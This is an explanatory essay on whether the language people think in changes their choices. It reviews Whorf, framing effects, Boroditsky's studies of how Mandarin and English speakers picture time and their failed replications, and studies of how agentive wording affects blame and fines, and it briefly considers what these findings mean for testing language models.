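# Linguistic relativity and decision-making: does the language a person thinks in change their choices, and what does that mean for testing language models?

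## What linguistic relativity claims and how language could affect a choice

Linguistic relativity is the claim that differences between languages cause differences in how their speakers think. Wilhelm von Humboldt and other German writers held versions of it in the nineteenth century, but the modern debate goes back to two Americans, the linguist Edward Sapir (1884–1939) and his student Benjamin Lee Whorf (1897–1941). Much of the research since then has dealt with perception and memory, for instance whether speakers of different languages sort colours or remember events differently. A narrower question is whether language also affects decisions, such as how much to save, whom to blame for an accident or whether to take a gamble. Researchers now study that question in language models, the programs behind chatbots, as well as in people.

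### The claim, strong and weak

Sapir wrote that people are "very much at the mercy of the particular language" of their society. Whorf (1941) opened *The Relation of Habitual Thought and Behavior to Language*, his best-known statement of the idea, with that passage. His main evidence came from Hopi, a language of Arizona. English speakers count days the way they count men ("ten days", "ten men"), although nobody ever sees ten days at once. Whorf argued that the shared plural leads English speakers to picture time as a row of identical units, like bottles. A Hopi speaker would instead use an ordinal, saying that visitors left after the tenth day rather than that they stayed ten days. Whorf linked these habits to behavior. He thought that picturing time as equal units makes it natural to pay wages by the hour and to charge rent, interest and insurance premiums by the period. Hopi life, in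 his account, emphasized preparation because tomorrow was the same day returning, still bearing the effects of today's work.

Linguistic relativity was therefore linked to economic behaviour from the start, but Whorf did not measure anyone's behaviour. He compared one language and its culture with a group of others, and he listed the dry climate, the isolation and the precarious farming as factors that could also have made the Hopi careful planners. He claimed only "connections but not correlations" between language and culture. Most of his description of Hopi came from a single speaker living in Manhattan. The linguist Ekkehart Malotki later studied Hopi speech and historical documents and found no evidence that the Hopi conceive of time as Whorf said.

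Neither Sapir nor Whorf stated a hypothesis. Another of Sapir's students, Harry Hoijer, coined the name "Sapir-Whorf hypothesis" in 1954, and the division into a strong and a weak form came later. The strong form, linguistic determinism, holds that language fixes what its speakers can think; most researchers have abandoned it. The weak form holds that language influences thought without making any thought impossible. Greek, for example, has separate basic words for light and dark blue and no single word that covers both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Whorfianism* cites an experiment in which Greek speakers were quicker to categorise chips of the two shades, though English speakers can see both shades too. Wolff and Holmes (2010), in *Linguistic Relativity*, reviewed work on motion, colour, space, number and other domains and found no support for determinism, but support for the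 idea that a language can make some distinctions difficult to avoid.

The weak form, that language influences thought somehow, is too vague to be proved wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a template for a version that evidence could contradict. It has a linguistic part (feature F is obligatory in one language and optional in another) and a psychological part (speaking the language with obligatory F has some specified relation to a cognitive effect C). For example, Spanish speakers must choose between an informal and a formal word for "you", and English speakers don't have to. One might conjecture that Spanish speakers therefore pay more attention to how formal a relationship is. This conjecture could be false even if the description of the grammar is correct. F must be obligatory in one of the languages because speakers who can leave out a distinction aren't forced into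 a habit of making it. If F is optional in both, a difference between the two populations may simply be cultural. A claim about decisions must also link the cognitive effect to what people choose, since people can notice something and still make the same choice.

### Thinking for speaking

The psychologist Dan Slobin proposed a more limited version in 1996. He argued that while people are putting thoughts into words, they attend to whatever their language requires or makes easy to express. He called this "thinking for speaking". Casasanto (2016), in *Linguistic relativity*, gives Slobin's example of verbs of motion. English verbs tend to express manner (run, fly, roll), Spanish verbs more often express path (enter, exit), and speakers of Spanish or Korean often leave manner out. Slobin's student Kyung-ju Oh showed English and Korean speakers videos of people strolling out of buildings or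 trudging along paths, asked them to describe each scene, and later gave them a surprise memory test. The two groups remembered paths and details such as the colour of a shirt equally well, but English speakers remembered more about manner.

This apparent effect on memory might have arisen because Oh's participants were consulting their own earlier descriptions. In later experiments by other researchers, language-specific differences of this sort disappeared when participants did a distracting verbal task at the same time, but remained when the distraction was non-verbal. If Slobin is right about the limit, language should affect a choice mainly when a person talks or reasons in words before making it. Researchers can test this with bilinguals, because on his view the difference should appear or disappear depending on which language they are preparing to speak.

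Casasanto and colleagues tried to find effects of language that talking to oneself could not explain. English speakers mostly describe duration as length ("a long time"), while Greek speakers mostly describe it as amount and call a long night "big". Participants watched a line grow across a screen or a container fill up, then clicked a mouse to reproduce the duration. The experimenters paired each of nine durations with each of nine lengths or volumes, so silently labelling a duration "long" could not have made participants' errors follow the length or volume. English speakers overestimated how long the longer lines took but were barely affected by how full the container was, while Greek speakers showed the opposite pattern. After English speakers practised Greek-style expressions for about twenty minutes, volume influenced their estimates as it did those of native Greek speakers.

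The training result is good evidence of causation, though a habit that twenty minutes can redirect is not very deep. Brown and Levinson (2009) weighed Slobin's idea against a different finding, from the many societies whose members use fixed directions such as north and south instead of left and right. To say later that a cup stood north of a plate, a person must have kept track of north at the time, well before planning any sentence. Lera Boroditsky's 2001 study of how Mandarin and English speakers judge the order of months is part of the same dispute over how far such habits persist when people are not speaking. Nobody in these tasks has to choose between two things they might want.

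### Four routes from language to choice

"Language changes decisions" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

A *structure effect* is a difference in choices caused by what a language's grammar or vocabulary makes its speakers express. For example, a manager in Madrid who writes to ask a new colleague for a favour has to choose between the familiar *tú* and the formal *usted*. Having to decide how close they are might lead her to ask for a smaller favour than a manager in London would. If grammar is responsible, the difference should appear across many languages that share the grammatical feature, including unrelated ones. It should also appear between neighbours who live similar lives but speak languages that differ in that feature. The economist Keith Chen's savings hypothesis, which links how a language's grammar handles the future to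 how much its speakers save, is a claim of this type.

Whorf's most famous story comes from his work as a fire inspector. He noticed that workers took great care around full gasoline drums but smoked and tossed cigarette stubs near "empty" ones, which held explosive vapour and were perhaps more dangerous. He blamed the word "empty". The psychologist Eric Lenneberg later objected that the story does not establish that the word caused the smoking. His objection is reasonable, because a drum with no liquid in it looks harmless whatever it is called. Even if Whorf was right, the story shows a *wording effect*, a difference in choices caused by two phrasings of the same facts within one language, rather than a difference between languages. A researcher could test for a wording effect by keeping the language the same and changing the phrase, for example by putting a sign reading "explosive vapour"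 on half of the drums and recording where people smoke.

Wording effects are easy to find. Capraro (2026), in *Behavioural economics has been missing a crucial variable*, gives the example of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if neither betrays than if both do. More players cooperate when it is called a "community game", even though the payoffs are the same. This complicates comparisons between languages. A translated question always differs from the original in wording, so the effect of one badly matched verb can be mistaken for a difference between English and Chinese.

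The *foreign language effect* is a difference between the choices people make in their native language and in one they learned later, whichever languages these are. A Brazilian couple in Toronto might feel less alarm or excitement about a mortgage offer in English than about the same offer in Portuguese. Boaz Keysar's experiments on risky choices made the effect well known. Researchers can test for it by comparing Portuguese speakers answering in English with English speakers answering in Portuguese. Both groups should shift in the same direction, away from what their compatriots choose in their native language. Under a structure effect, anyone answering in Portuguese would lean towards the Portuguese pattern, whether or not it was their native language.

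Finally, a language can serve as a *cue to a culture*. A bilingual woman in Hong Kong who is asked whether she would lend money to a cousin may think of her family's expectations if the question is in Cantonese, and of the office where she speaks English if it is in English. To test this explanation, a researcher could keep the question in English, mention her grandparents' house, and see whether her answer shifts in the same way. If it is right, a single language should also call up different norms in different places, as Spanish might in Seville and Lima. This explanation is the hardest to rule out in comparisons between native speakers of different languages, because they usually grew up with different customs too.

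When bilinguals answer a questionnaire in two languages, the grammar, the wording, the cultural cues and whether they are using their native language can all change at once. A difference between the two sets of answers therefore doesn't show which of these changes caused it.

### Risk, framing and waiting

Studies in this area often involve two kinds of choice. The first is between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble. People are risk averse when they prefer the guaranteed outcome to a gamble with the same expected value, which is the gamble's average result over many plays.

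The standard test of how wording moves such preferences is the "Asian disease" problem, from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease on course to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between these programmes:

- Program A saves 200 people. (72 percent chose it.)
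- Program B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. (28 percent)

A second group, of 155, read the same story with other descriptions:

- Under Program C, 400 people die. (22 percent)
- Under Program D there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. (78 percent)

A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. Support for the sure option fell by 50 percentage points when the description changed from lives saved to lives lost. This is the framing effect, a change in choice when the same outcomes are described as gains instead of losses. It is one kind of wording effect. To explain it, Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life counts slightly less than the one before. Saving 200 people would then feel more than a third as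 good as saving 600, which favours the sure option, while losing 400 would feel more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, which favours the gamble.

The sure option, "200 people will be saved", leaves the other 400 unmentioned, while the gamble describes both of its outcomes. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions in Gains and Losses*, tested 18 combinations of descriptions and found that these differences in completeness explained a good deal of people's preferences. A framing effect remained even when every option was fully described, though only 97 participants saw that version. In 2026 DeKay repeated the experiment with 1,697 people, 477 of whom chose between complete descriptions, and got the same results. The effect is real, but its size depends on small details of wording that a translator can change without noticing.

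The other common choice is between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Economists describe patience by a discount rate, the yearly rate at which a person values a reward less because it comes later. In the simplest model, a reward r that arrives in t years has, for a person with discount rate d, a present value of

value = r / (1 + d)^t

A person with an annual discount rate of 5 percent values $1,000 due in two years at 1,000 / 1.05², or about $907 today. A person with a rate of 20 percent values it at about $694. If both are offered $800 now instead, the first will wait and the second will take the $800. Researchers usually infer the rate from people's choices. If someone finds $800 today and $1,000 in two years equally attractive, then (1 + d)² = 1.25, so their discount rate d is roughly 12 percent. Studies of language and patience test whether this rate differs between speakers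 of different languages, or changes when one person switches languages.

An effect size measures how large a difference is, often in standard deviations. It does not measure how confident one can be that the difference was not due to chance. In preregistration, researchers record their hypothesis, sample size and planned analysis before they collect data, so that they cannot later choose an analysis because it gives the result they want. A direct replication repeats a study with the same materials and procedure on new participants.

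### Language models as respondents

A language model is a program that computes how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and computing again. In training, the program adjusts billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. The writing is in many languages, usually with far more English than any other. The model uses the same internal numbers for all of them, so a pattern it learned from English text can appear in an answer in Swahili.

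Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text influences the answer because the model processes it when generating what follows. This adds a second language variable, since the *reasoning language*, in which the model writes its steps, can differ from the *input language*, in which the question is asked. Either one may not be the language of the model's internal processing, if it makes sense to say that processing has a language.

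Researchers use such models as simulated respondents, asking them to answer a survey or an experiment as a human participant would. This costs little, and researchers can give one model the disease problem a thousand times in each of twenty languages. It also removes a persistent difficulty in human studies. A Korean speaker and a Spanish speaker differ in far more than language, whereas a model has the same training history whatever language the question is in. The cultural cue remains, though, because people in Korea wrote most of the Korean text. Testing models also matters in practice because, as Capraro points out, people increasingly consult AI systems in words about what to buy, how to invest and which medical option to consider.

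A model may inherit a human language-dependent pattern from text. It learns to predict what people write in each language, and people write about their decisions, so it could pick up whatever is distinctive in the choices of Korean speakers along with their grammar. The model may instead lack the pattern because its cause in humans was never written down. If the foreign language effect comes from the effort of reading a second language, or from childhood memories tied to a first, a model has no obvious reason to show it, since it had no childhood. Matching the human result would not prove inheritance, because the disease problem is famous and the published percentages may have been in the model's training data. A model's choices may also differ between languages simply because it is worse at the languages it has seen less of.

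If a model lacks the pattern, a researcher who uses it in place of Korean respondents will mispredict their answers. Two customers of the same bank could get different advice about the same loan by asking in different languages if the model has learned the pattern.

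## Mandarin and English speakers on the order of months

Mandarin speakers often use the words for "up" and "down" to talk about time. Last month is *shàng ge yuè*, the "up" month, and next month is *xià ge yuè*, the "down" month. They also have horizontal expressions, built on *qián* ("front") and *hòu* ("back"). English speakers mostly use horizontal words, as when they look forward to a holiday or put a bad year behind them. They have a few vertical phrases, such as handing knowledge down to the next generation, but these are not systematic. In *Does Language Shape Thought?*, Boroditsky (2001) concluded that this difference affects how people think about time even when they are using none of these words. Several other researchers later tried to repeat her result and failed.

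### The problem with translated instructions

Earlier researchers had usually compared speakers of two languages by testing each group in its own language. Boroditsky mainly objected that nobody can be certain the two groups are then doing the same task. Suppose an experimenter shows people some objects and asks, "Which one is the same?" The word for "same" may be closer to "identical" in one language and to "similar in its relations" in the other. The groups may then pick different objects because they are answering different questions. Short instructions do not solve this problem, since a single word can cause it.

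She also objected that a difference between groups working in their own languages might be only thinking for speaking. She added that in a task such as sorting objects into categories, people have to settle on a rule, so they may consciously adopt the one their language suggests.

Her solution was to give everyone the same English sentences and measure how fast they answered, since response speed is hard to adjust on purpose. Any influence of Mandarin would then have to persist while its speakers were reading English. But the Mandarin speakers were working in a foreign language, and they may have silently translated the sentences back into Mandarin. This method also doesn't work for researchers who want to vary the language of the question itself, such as those who put one question to a language model in English and in Mandarin. They need other safeguards, such as having a second translator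 turn the question back into the original language.

### Three experiments at Stanford

Each trial in Experiment 1 consisted of three true-or-false questions, two about pictures and then one about months, such as "March comes earlier than April". In a horizontal trial, a participant might see two worms in a row and read that one was ahead of the other. In a vertical trial, the picture might show one ball above another. Boroditsky reasoned that thinking about objects along one axis would briefly make it easier to think about anything else along that axis, an effect psychologists call priming. Someone who imagines the months in a column should therefore answer the month question faster after seeing the balls than after seeing the worms.

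The participants were 26 native English speakers and 20 native Mandarin speakers, all students at Stanford. The Mandarin speakers had started learning English at an average age of almost 13. English speakers answered the questions about months faster after horizontal pictures (2,128 milliseconds) than after vertical ones (2,300). Mandarin speakers verified "earlier" and "later" statements faster after vertical pictures (2,347 milliseconds) than after horizontal ones (2,503).

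When the statement used "before" or "after", the Mandarin speakers were faster following horizontal pictures (2,340 milliseconds) than vertical ones (2,509). Boroditsky had predicted this as well. In her view, "before" and "after" are horizontal metaphors that make any reader think of a horizontal line, whereas "earlier" and "later" have no direction, so people rely on habit. The contrast between the two kinds of statement was only just statistically significant among the 20 Mandarin speakers, meaning that chance alone would produce one so large slightly less than one time in twenty.

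For Experiment 2 she recruited 25 students who had learned Mandarin first and started English between ages 3 and 13. She measured each person's vertical bias by subtracting their average time after vertical pictures from their average time after horizontal ones. The later a student had started English, the larger the bias tended to be (r = .47, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The number of years they had spent with English made no detectable difference. The average bias was only 54 milliseconds, about a third of the figure in Experiment 1. With 25 people the correlation is imprecise, and a standard calculation gives a range of about .1 to .7 for the true value. Children who start English at 3 have also probably grown up with different surroundings, including different books and calendars, from those who start at 13.

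Experiment 3 was meant to separate language from the rest of culture. Seventy native English speakers learned to talk about time vertically. They worked out the rule from examples such as "Monday is above Tuesday", then judged 90 statements such as "Nixon was president above Clinton". Immediately afterwards they did Experiment 1, verifying "earlier" and "later" statements in 2,185 milliseconds after vertical pictures and 2,262 after horizontal ones. Like the Mandarin speakers, they were faster after vertical pictures, but the difference was half as large.

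The lesson probably caused the difference, since the trained and untrained students came from the same university and spoke the same native language. But this is closer to a wording effect than to a structure effect. People who have just spent several minutes putting Monday above Tuesday may well keep doing so for a while, and we can't infer from this what a lifetime of saying *shàng* does. The result is also somewhat hard to reconcile with Experiment 2, in which many years of English had apparently not weakened the vertical habit.

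### Attempts to repeat the result

In *Spatial Language and Temporal Cognition*, a Swarthmore College thesis, January (2002) gave the task to English speakers, who were expected to be faster after horizontal pictures. With his own drawings of plain shapes, they took 2,271 milliseconds after horizontal pictures and 2,250 after vertical ones. With Boroditsky's worms and balls, they took 2,243 and 2,246. A third attempt, with extra practice and encouragement to relax, produced no reliable difference either. His participants made errors on 17 to 21 percent of trials, compared with about 7 percent in the original study.

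When January consulted Boroditsky, she pointed out that his program moved on after five seconds even if the person hadn't answered, while hers had waited for an answer and she had discarded the slow ones later. He accepted that this difference might matter, but asked what it would mean if such small changes could eliminate the effect.

January and Kako (2007), in *Re-evaluating evidence for linguistic relativity*, reported six failed attempts to replicate the 2001 paper's result and concluded that the paper gave the Whorfian hypothesis no support. Boroditsky, Fuhrman and McCormick (2011), in *Do English and Mandarin speakers think about time differently?*, describe two errors in the programs that make this evidence weaker than six failures would otherwise be. Different questions about months followed the vertical and horizontal pictures, so a harder set of months could have hidden an effect.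 In three of the studies, all the "before" and "after" statements came in the first half and all the "earlier" and "later" statements in the second. The errors were discovered after the journal had accepted the paper. January and Kako wrote a corrected program but stopped testing after eight participants because the early results looked unpromising.

In *Do Chinese and English speakers think about time differently?* (2007), the psychologist Jenn-Yeu Chen estimated that Chinese speakers use horizontal metaphors for time more often than vertical ones. Vertical metaphors made up 36 percent of the spatial metaphors for time in the written Mandarin he examined. He argued that there was therefore no logical reason to expect Chinese speakers to think of time vertically. Boroditsky and colleagues replied that the hypothesis compares two languages, so vertical metaphors need only be more common in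 Mandarin than in English, as they clearly are.

Their reply supports a weaker prediction than Boroditsky's. If nearly two-thirds of the metaphors are horizontal, one might expect Mandarin speakers to favour the horizontal less than English speakers do. It is much less obvious why they should be faster after vertical pictures than after horizontal ones, as she predicted and reported in 2001.

Chen also tried and failed four times to replicate the experiments. His studies included 73 Mandarin speakers but only 14 English speakers, who were living in Taiwan and took part in one of the four studies. Boroditsky and colleagues criticised Chen, as well as January and Kako, for relying almost entirely on one language group. They argued that vertical and horizontal pictures differ in many uncontrolled ways and one kind may be easier to process, so only a difference between groups doing the same task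 would be informative.

This is a fair criticism of all but one of the failures. *Evidence Against Linguistic Relativity in Chinese and English* (Tse and Altarriba, 2008) compared Chinese-English bilinguals with English monolinguals and found that both groups were faster after vertical pictures. The bilinguals' results alone would have seemed to confirm the original finding. The study was not a direct replication, because its materials differed from Boroditsky's, but it met the standard she and her co-authors set and did not find the difference between the groups.

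By 2011 Boroditsky's laboratory had also obtained inconsistent results with the task. She and her colleagues blamed its design. The worms stood side by side on the screen while the sentences said "ahead" and "behind", so the task mixed a left-right line with a front-back one. It also did not test direction, although someone who pictures time vertically should have a definite idea of which end is earlier.

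### Photographs and pointing

In the task that replaced it, Boroditsky and colleagues showed people two photographs, one after the other, such as Woody Allen at two ages. Participants pressed one key if the second picture showed an earlier time than the first and another if it showed a later time. Some participants had the keys side by side, and others had one above the other. Halfway through, the keys swapped meanings. Anyone who pictures earlier times as higher should be quicker when "earlier" is the upper key. The participants were 118 native English speakers and 63 native Mandarin speakers in California, and all received instructions in English.

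Fuhrman, McCormick and colleagues (2011), in *How Linguistic and Cultural Forces Shape Conceptions of Time*, ran a similar experiment with 59 students at Stanford and 75 in Shanghai. The table gives the average time people saved when the "earlier" key was on the left instead of the right, and when it was on top instead of at the bottom.

| Study | Native language | "Earlier" on the left | "Earlier" on top |
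|---|---|---|---|
| Boroditsky and colleagues | English | 288 ms | −17 ms |
| Boroditsky and colleagues | Mandarin | 232 ms | 170 ms |
| Fuhrman and colleagues | English | 109 ms | 19 ms |
| Fuhrman and colleagues | Mandarin | 118 ms | 244 ms |

Both groups put earlier times on the left, matching the left-to-right direction in which they read. Only the Mandarin speakers also put earlier times on top. In California, the Mandarin speakers' left-right effect was larger than their vertical one, so they were not thinking of time as mainly vertical. They were slower overall than the English speakers in both studies, and slower groups often show larger differences in milliseconds, but slowness could not explain their vertical effect, because English speakers had almost none to enlarge.

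Fuhrman and colleagues gave each group instructions in its native language, whereas Boroditsky had insisted ten years earlier on using one language for both groups, which avoids differences in translation. This probably matters less here, because a slightly mistranslated instruction seems unlikely to make people respond faster with the upper key. The California study, which used one language for both groups, also found a difference in the same direction.

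In their other experiment, the experimenter pointed to a spot in the air in front of the participant's chest and asked, "If this here is today, where would you put yesterday?" Among the 377 participants, those who knew no Mandarin arranged time vertically in about 2.5 percent of trials. Bilinguals with good Mandarin did so in 15 percent when the experimenter spoke English and in 43 to 44 percent when the experimenter spoke Mandarin.

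The jump from 15 to over 40 percent compares different groups of people. The bilinguals who answered in English were at Stanford or a community college and were 24 years old on average. Only 47 answered in Mandarin. The experimenters met most of them outside a public library or an Asian supermarket in Cupertino, and this group's average age was 36. The rest were in Taiwan. Fuhrman and colleagues analysed the bilinguals separately and reported only one significant predictor of top-to-bottom arrangements, the language of the test.

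If that jump is real, it suggests that much depends on the language in use at the moment, as thinking for speaking would predict. Mandarin could also be acting as a cultural cue. Fuhrman and colleagues cite an experiment in which bilinguals were more likely to arrange time vertically when the pictures showed a Chinese actor rather than an American one. Wording matters within Mandarin too. A speaker can say "last week" with either *shàng* or *qián*, and Lai and Boroditsky (2013), in *The Immediate and Chronic Influence of Spatio-Temporal Metaphors*, used such pairs to vary the metaphor while keeping the language the same. Mandarin speakers were twice as likely to arrange time vertically after a vertical phrase as after a horizontal one.

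### Writing direction

Traditional Chinese text runs in vertical columns, so earlier words appear above later ones. Mainland China officially changed to horizontal text in 1956, while vertical text has remained common in Taiwan. Reading direction affects how people lay out time horizontally. Hebrew speakers, who read from right to left, also tend to arrange events from right to left. Mandarin speakers' habit of thinking about time vertically might therefore come from reading vertical text rather than from the words *shàng* and *xià*.

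Boroditsky rejected this explanation in 2001. She argued that if reading were responsible, Mandarin speakers should have been faster after vertical pictures regardless of the statement's wording, but they were slower when it used "before" or "after". This argument is weak because, on her own account, the horizontal metaphor in "before" can override a vertical habit that comes from speaking Mandarin. It could just as well override one that comes from reading.

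The later studies offer better evidence against the idea that reading vertical text causes the effect. All the Shanghai students said they read and wrote only horizontally, from left to right, yet they still showed the 244-millisecond effect. In the pointing experiment, bilinguals who sometimes read vertical text arranged time vertically in 23 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent for those who never did, but the difference was not reliable.

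Chen, Friederich and Shu (2013) tested the reading explanation in *Whether Chinese Speakers Think about Time More Vertically*. They had 56 students in Taipei and 56 in Beijing read short essays, printed either horizontally or vertically, for 15 to 20 minutes before doing the photograph task. The Taipei students, who saw vertical text far more often in daily life, showed a larger effect with vertical keys than with horizontal ones, but this difference disappeared in those who had just read horizontal text. The Beijing students showed no such difference overall. Since both groups speak Mandarin, Chen and colleagues concluded that reading experience explains the vertical bias better than metaphor does.

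Two details weaken that conclusion. Beijing students who had just read vertical text showed a horizontal bias, the opposite of what the reading explanation predicts. Also, Chen and colleagues defined "vertical bias" as a vertical effect larger than the horizontal one. In Beijing the two effects were about equal, so people who seldom read vertical text were apparently still quicker with "earlier" on top. Mandarin speakers had differed from English speakers in this way in 2011. The experiment shows that reading can shift the balance between the two effects, which explains why Mandarin speakers from different places give different results. But it included no English speakers, so it cannot show that the two languages have no effect.

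### What is left of the claim

Chen and O'Seaghdha (2013), in *Do mandarin and English speakers think about time differently?*, reviewed all of this work and judged that there was only weak evidence that the two groups think about time in a "categorically different way" because of their metaphors. Results varied with the task, the language of the instructions, the cultural content of the pictures, where participants were tested, and their experience with other languages and vertical print. This assessment is reasonable, though by then Boroditsky and her colleagues were arguing that the difference was one of degree.

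Later work has mostly supported a difference of that kind. *Mental Representations of Time in English Monolinguals, Mandarin Monolinguals, and Mandarin–English Bilinguals* reports that people who speak only English use a front-to-back line, while people who speak only Mandarin use the same line and a weaker vertical one. In Hong Kong, Zhu and Hsu found that Mandarin and Cantonese speakers both responded faster along the left-right axis than the vertical one, which matches the direction they mostly read in. Hendricks and Boroditsky followed up the training experiment and again found a vertical time line among English speakers, according to *When time stands upright*. However, *The Variability of Mental Timeline in Vertical Dimension* calls the vertical line "very unstable", because what people have just seen can change it. A recent review, *Time in mind*, still presents the contrast between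 horizontal and vertical time as the best-documented example of linguistic influence. The many studies of this contrast have not settled its cause.

The 2001 priming task should no longer count as evidence, since even its inventor could not get consistent results from it. The photograph and pointing tasks support a smaller claim, that Mandarin speakers place earlier events above later ones more readily than English speakers do. The difference is roughly a fifth of a second in pressing a key, or 15 percent of pointing responses for Mandarin speakers against 2.5 percent for English speakers when everyone is tested in English. Metaphor probably contributes, given the effects of training and of wording within Mandarin, but nobody has cleanly separated its long-term influence from that of reading and other parts of a Chinese upbringing.

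These figures don't measure decisions. In the California photograph study, the participants included in the analysis chose the right key about 95 percent of the time. Mandarin and English speakers agreed about which picture came earlier and differed in how quickly they answered when the keys were in a given position. Boroditsky and colleagues remarked that how people conceive of time affects their behaviour, but the research they cited, on risk taking and stealing, concerns how strongly people are oriented towards the past, present or future, not whether they picture the future below them or in front.

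To link reaction times to choices, a researcher would have to show that picturing next year as lower down changes how far away it seems or how much people value a reward that arrives then. It is unclear which direction such an effect would take, since next year is no nearer or farther away on a vertical line than on a horizontal one.

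## Wording, blame and fines after an accident

Research on accidents comes closer to an actual decision, because someone has to judge who was at fault and how much they should pay. English speakers can describe an accident with agentive wording, which makes a person the subject ("she broke the vase"), or non-agentive wording, which mentions nobody ("the vase broke"). The passive "the vase was broken" differs from non-agentive wording because it still suggests that somebody broke it. Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, tested whether the choice between agentive and non-agentive wording affects blame and fines.

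Old court records suggested that wording might affect verdicts. At the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, trials between 1674 and 1913 ended in a guilty verdict 76 percent of the time if the record contained "broke it", and 70 percent if it contained "it broke". The figures for "burned it" and "it burned" were 77 and 57 percent. But as Fausey and Boroditsky pointed out, people may have used phrases like "broke it" more often when the defendant really was guilty. An experiment avoids this problem by giving different readers different descriptions of the same accident.

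### A fire in a restaurant

In Study 1, 236 Stanford students read that a Mrs. Smith got up from dinner and accidentally started a fire. The two reports began and ended identically and used the same nouns, verbs and adjectives. They differed in six places:

| Agentive report | Non-agentive report |
|---|---|
| she flopped her napkin on the candle | her napkin flopped on the candle |
| she had ignited the napkin | the napkin had ignited |
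| she toppled the candle | the candle toppled |
| (she) ignited the tablecloth | the tablecloth ignited |
| she overturned the table | the table overturned |
| (she) ignited the carpet | the carpet ignited |

The students rated Mrs. Smith's blame from 1 to 7, then decided how much of the $1,500 damage she should pay. On average, those who read the agentive report gave her 4.83 for blame and charged her $935, while the others gave her 4.01 and charged her $689. Both differences were about half a standard deviation (d = 0.53 for blame and 0.52 for money), which psychologists conventionally call a medium effect.

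Study 2 was meant to test whether wording affects the payment directly or only through blame. Another 179 students read one of the same reports and learned that an independent panel had scored Mrs. Smith's blame as 1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8. The average amount they charged her rose with the score, from $426 to $615 to $974. Readers of the agentive report charged $731 on average, and readers of the non-agentive report charged $578. Fausey and Boroditsky concluded that wording can influence a penalty even when blame is held constant. This doesn't quite follow, because only the panel's opinion was held constant. The students didn't give their own blame ratings, and any who thought the panel too lenient could have charged more for that reason.

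The two reports also don't give the same information. "She toppled the candle" identifies Mrs. Smith as the cause, while "the candle toppled" leaves open whether somebody else bumped the table. Readers who charged her less after the second report could have been responding sensibly to weaker evidence. They might also have wondered why the writer chose one phrase over the other. Fausey and Boroditsky acknowledged that framing studies often have this problem.

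### An accident on television

Study 3 partly addresses the objection, since participants could see the event for themselves. It concerned the 2004 Super Bowl half-time show, which ended with Justin Timberlake exposing Janet Jackson's breast on national television. The 589 participants, recruited online, read either that Timberlake "unfastened a snap and tore part of the bodice" or that the snap unfastened and the bodice tore. Some only read the report, while others also watched the last six seconds of the performance, before or after reading. Nearly all already knew about the incident, and two-thirds had seen the video before.

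Participants divided the blame between Timberlake, Jackson and chance. Timberlake got 39 percent after the agentive report and 30 percent after the non-agentive one, while chance got 34 and 43 percent, respectively. The effect was not detectably smaller among people who watched the video.

Participants also proposed fines after reading that a regulator had tried to fine the broadcaster, CBS, $550,000. They fined Timberlake an average of $88,818 after the agentive report, 53 percent more than the $57,989 average after the non-agentive one. Part of this gap arose because more of the people who read the agentive report fined him at all (47 percent against 39). Among those who did fine him, the agentive report raised the average fine by about 26 percent. The wording made no difference to what people thought Jackson or CBS should pay.

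Since the wording still had an effect when people watched the video, the effect can't come entirely from readers imagining different events. But six seconds of dancing don't show whether Timberlake meant to tear the costume, so people may have relied on the report to decide. A California judge's 2008 ruling on the title of a ballot measure now looks too confident in stating that there is "nothing inherently argumentative or prejudicial about transitive verbs", meaning verbs with an object, as in "tore the bodice".

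### The replication in English and Croatian

The effect has replicated well in English. Sudo, Durant and colleagues found it again among undergraduates, with no sign that it depended on the race of the person who caused the accident (*'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'*, 2019). Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić ran the most careful test (*Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, 2022). They repeated both restaurant experiments in English with native speakers living in the United States, and in Croatian with students in Croatia.

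The effect sizes appear in Posavec (2023), *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja*, a master's thesis that Tonković supervised. Posavec gives 532 as the number of respondents in the replication's analysis but doesn't break it down by experiment or country. In the table, η² is the share of the variation in fines that wording accounts for.

| Participants | Blame, first experiment | Fine, first experiment | Fine with a panel score, second experiment |
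|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford students (original) | d = 0.53 | d = 0.52 | η² = 0.03 |
| American adults | d = 0.58 | d = 0.47 | η² = 0.04 |
| Croatian students | d = 0.18 | no effect | no effect |

Tonković and colleagues also asked how active a part Mrs. Smith had played in the fire, to check that readers had picked up the difference between the reports. The Americans had in both experiments, but the Croatians had only in the first, so the Croatian result in the second is weak evidence on whether agentive wording raises fines.

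One explanation they discuss is that normal wording differs between English and Croatian. English speakers usually describe accidents agentively, naming the person who caused them, so "the candle toppled" stands out and may sound like an excuse. If Croatian speakers usually leave the person out, the agentive report would stand out instead and sound like an accusation, but perhaps a weak one, because readers know that nobody intended the fire. Nobody has measured which wording Croatian speakers prefer. Posavec guesses at one point that Croatian is mostly agentive, like English, and at another that it is closer to Spanish and Japanese.

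The difference may also have little to do with grammar. Croatian students may rarely eat in restaurants with candles on the table. They also may not expect a guest to pay for accidental damage, even when the guest is at fault, which would explain why wording affected blame in the first experiment but not the fine. The Americans were paid adults, while the Croatians were unpaid students who may have read less attentively.

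Posavec tested whether the effect depended on the restaurant story by writing 13 new accident stories in Croatian, which 462 people aged 18 to 30 judged. Agentive wording raised blame in four of the stories, by 0.18 to 0.31 standard deviations, but did not raise punishment in any. Only one of the four increases remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. In that story a man loses control of a drone, and the non-agentive version says the drone itself headed for a cyclist, which gives readers something else to blame. Everyone first read a story about a broken freezer, which had six altered verbs like the original restaurant story. Its agentive version produced slightly less blame than the non-agentive one (4.39 against 4.51), a difference well within chance.

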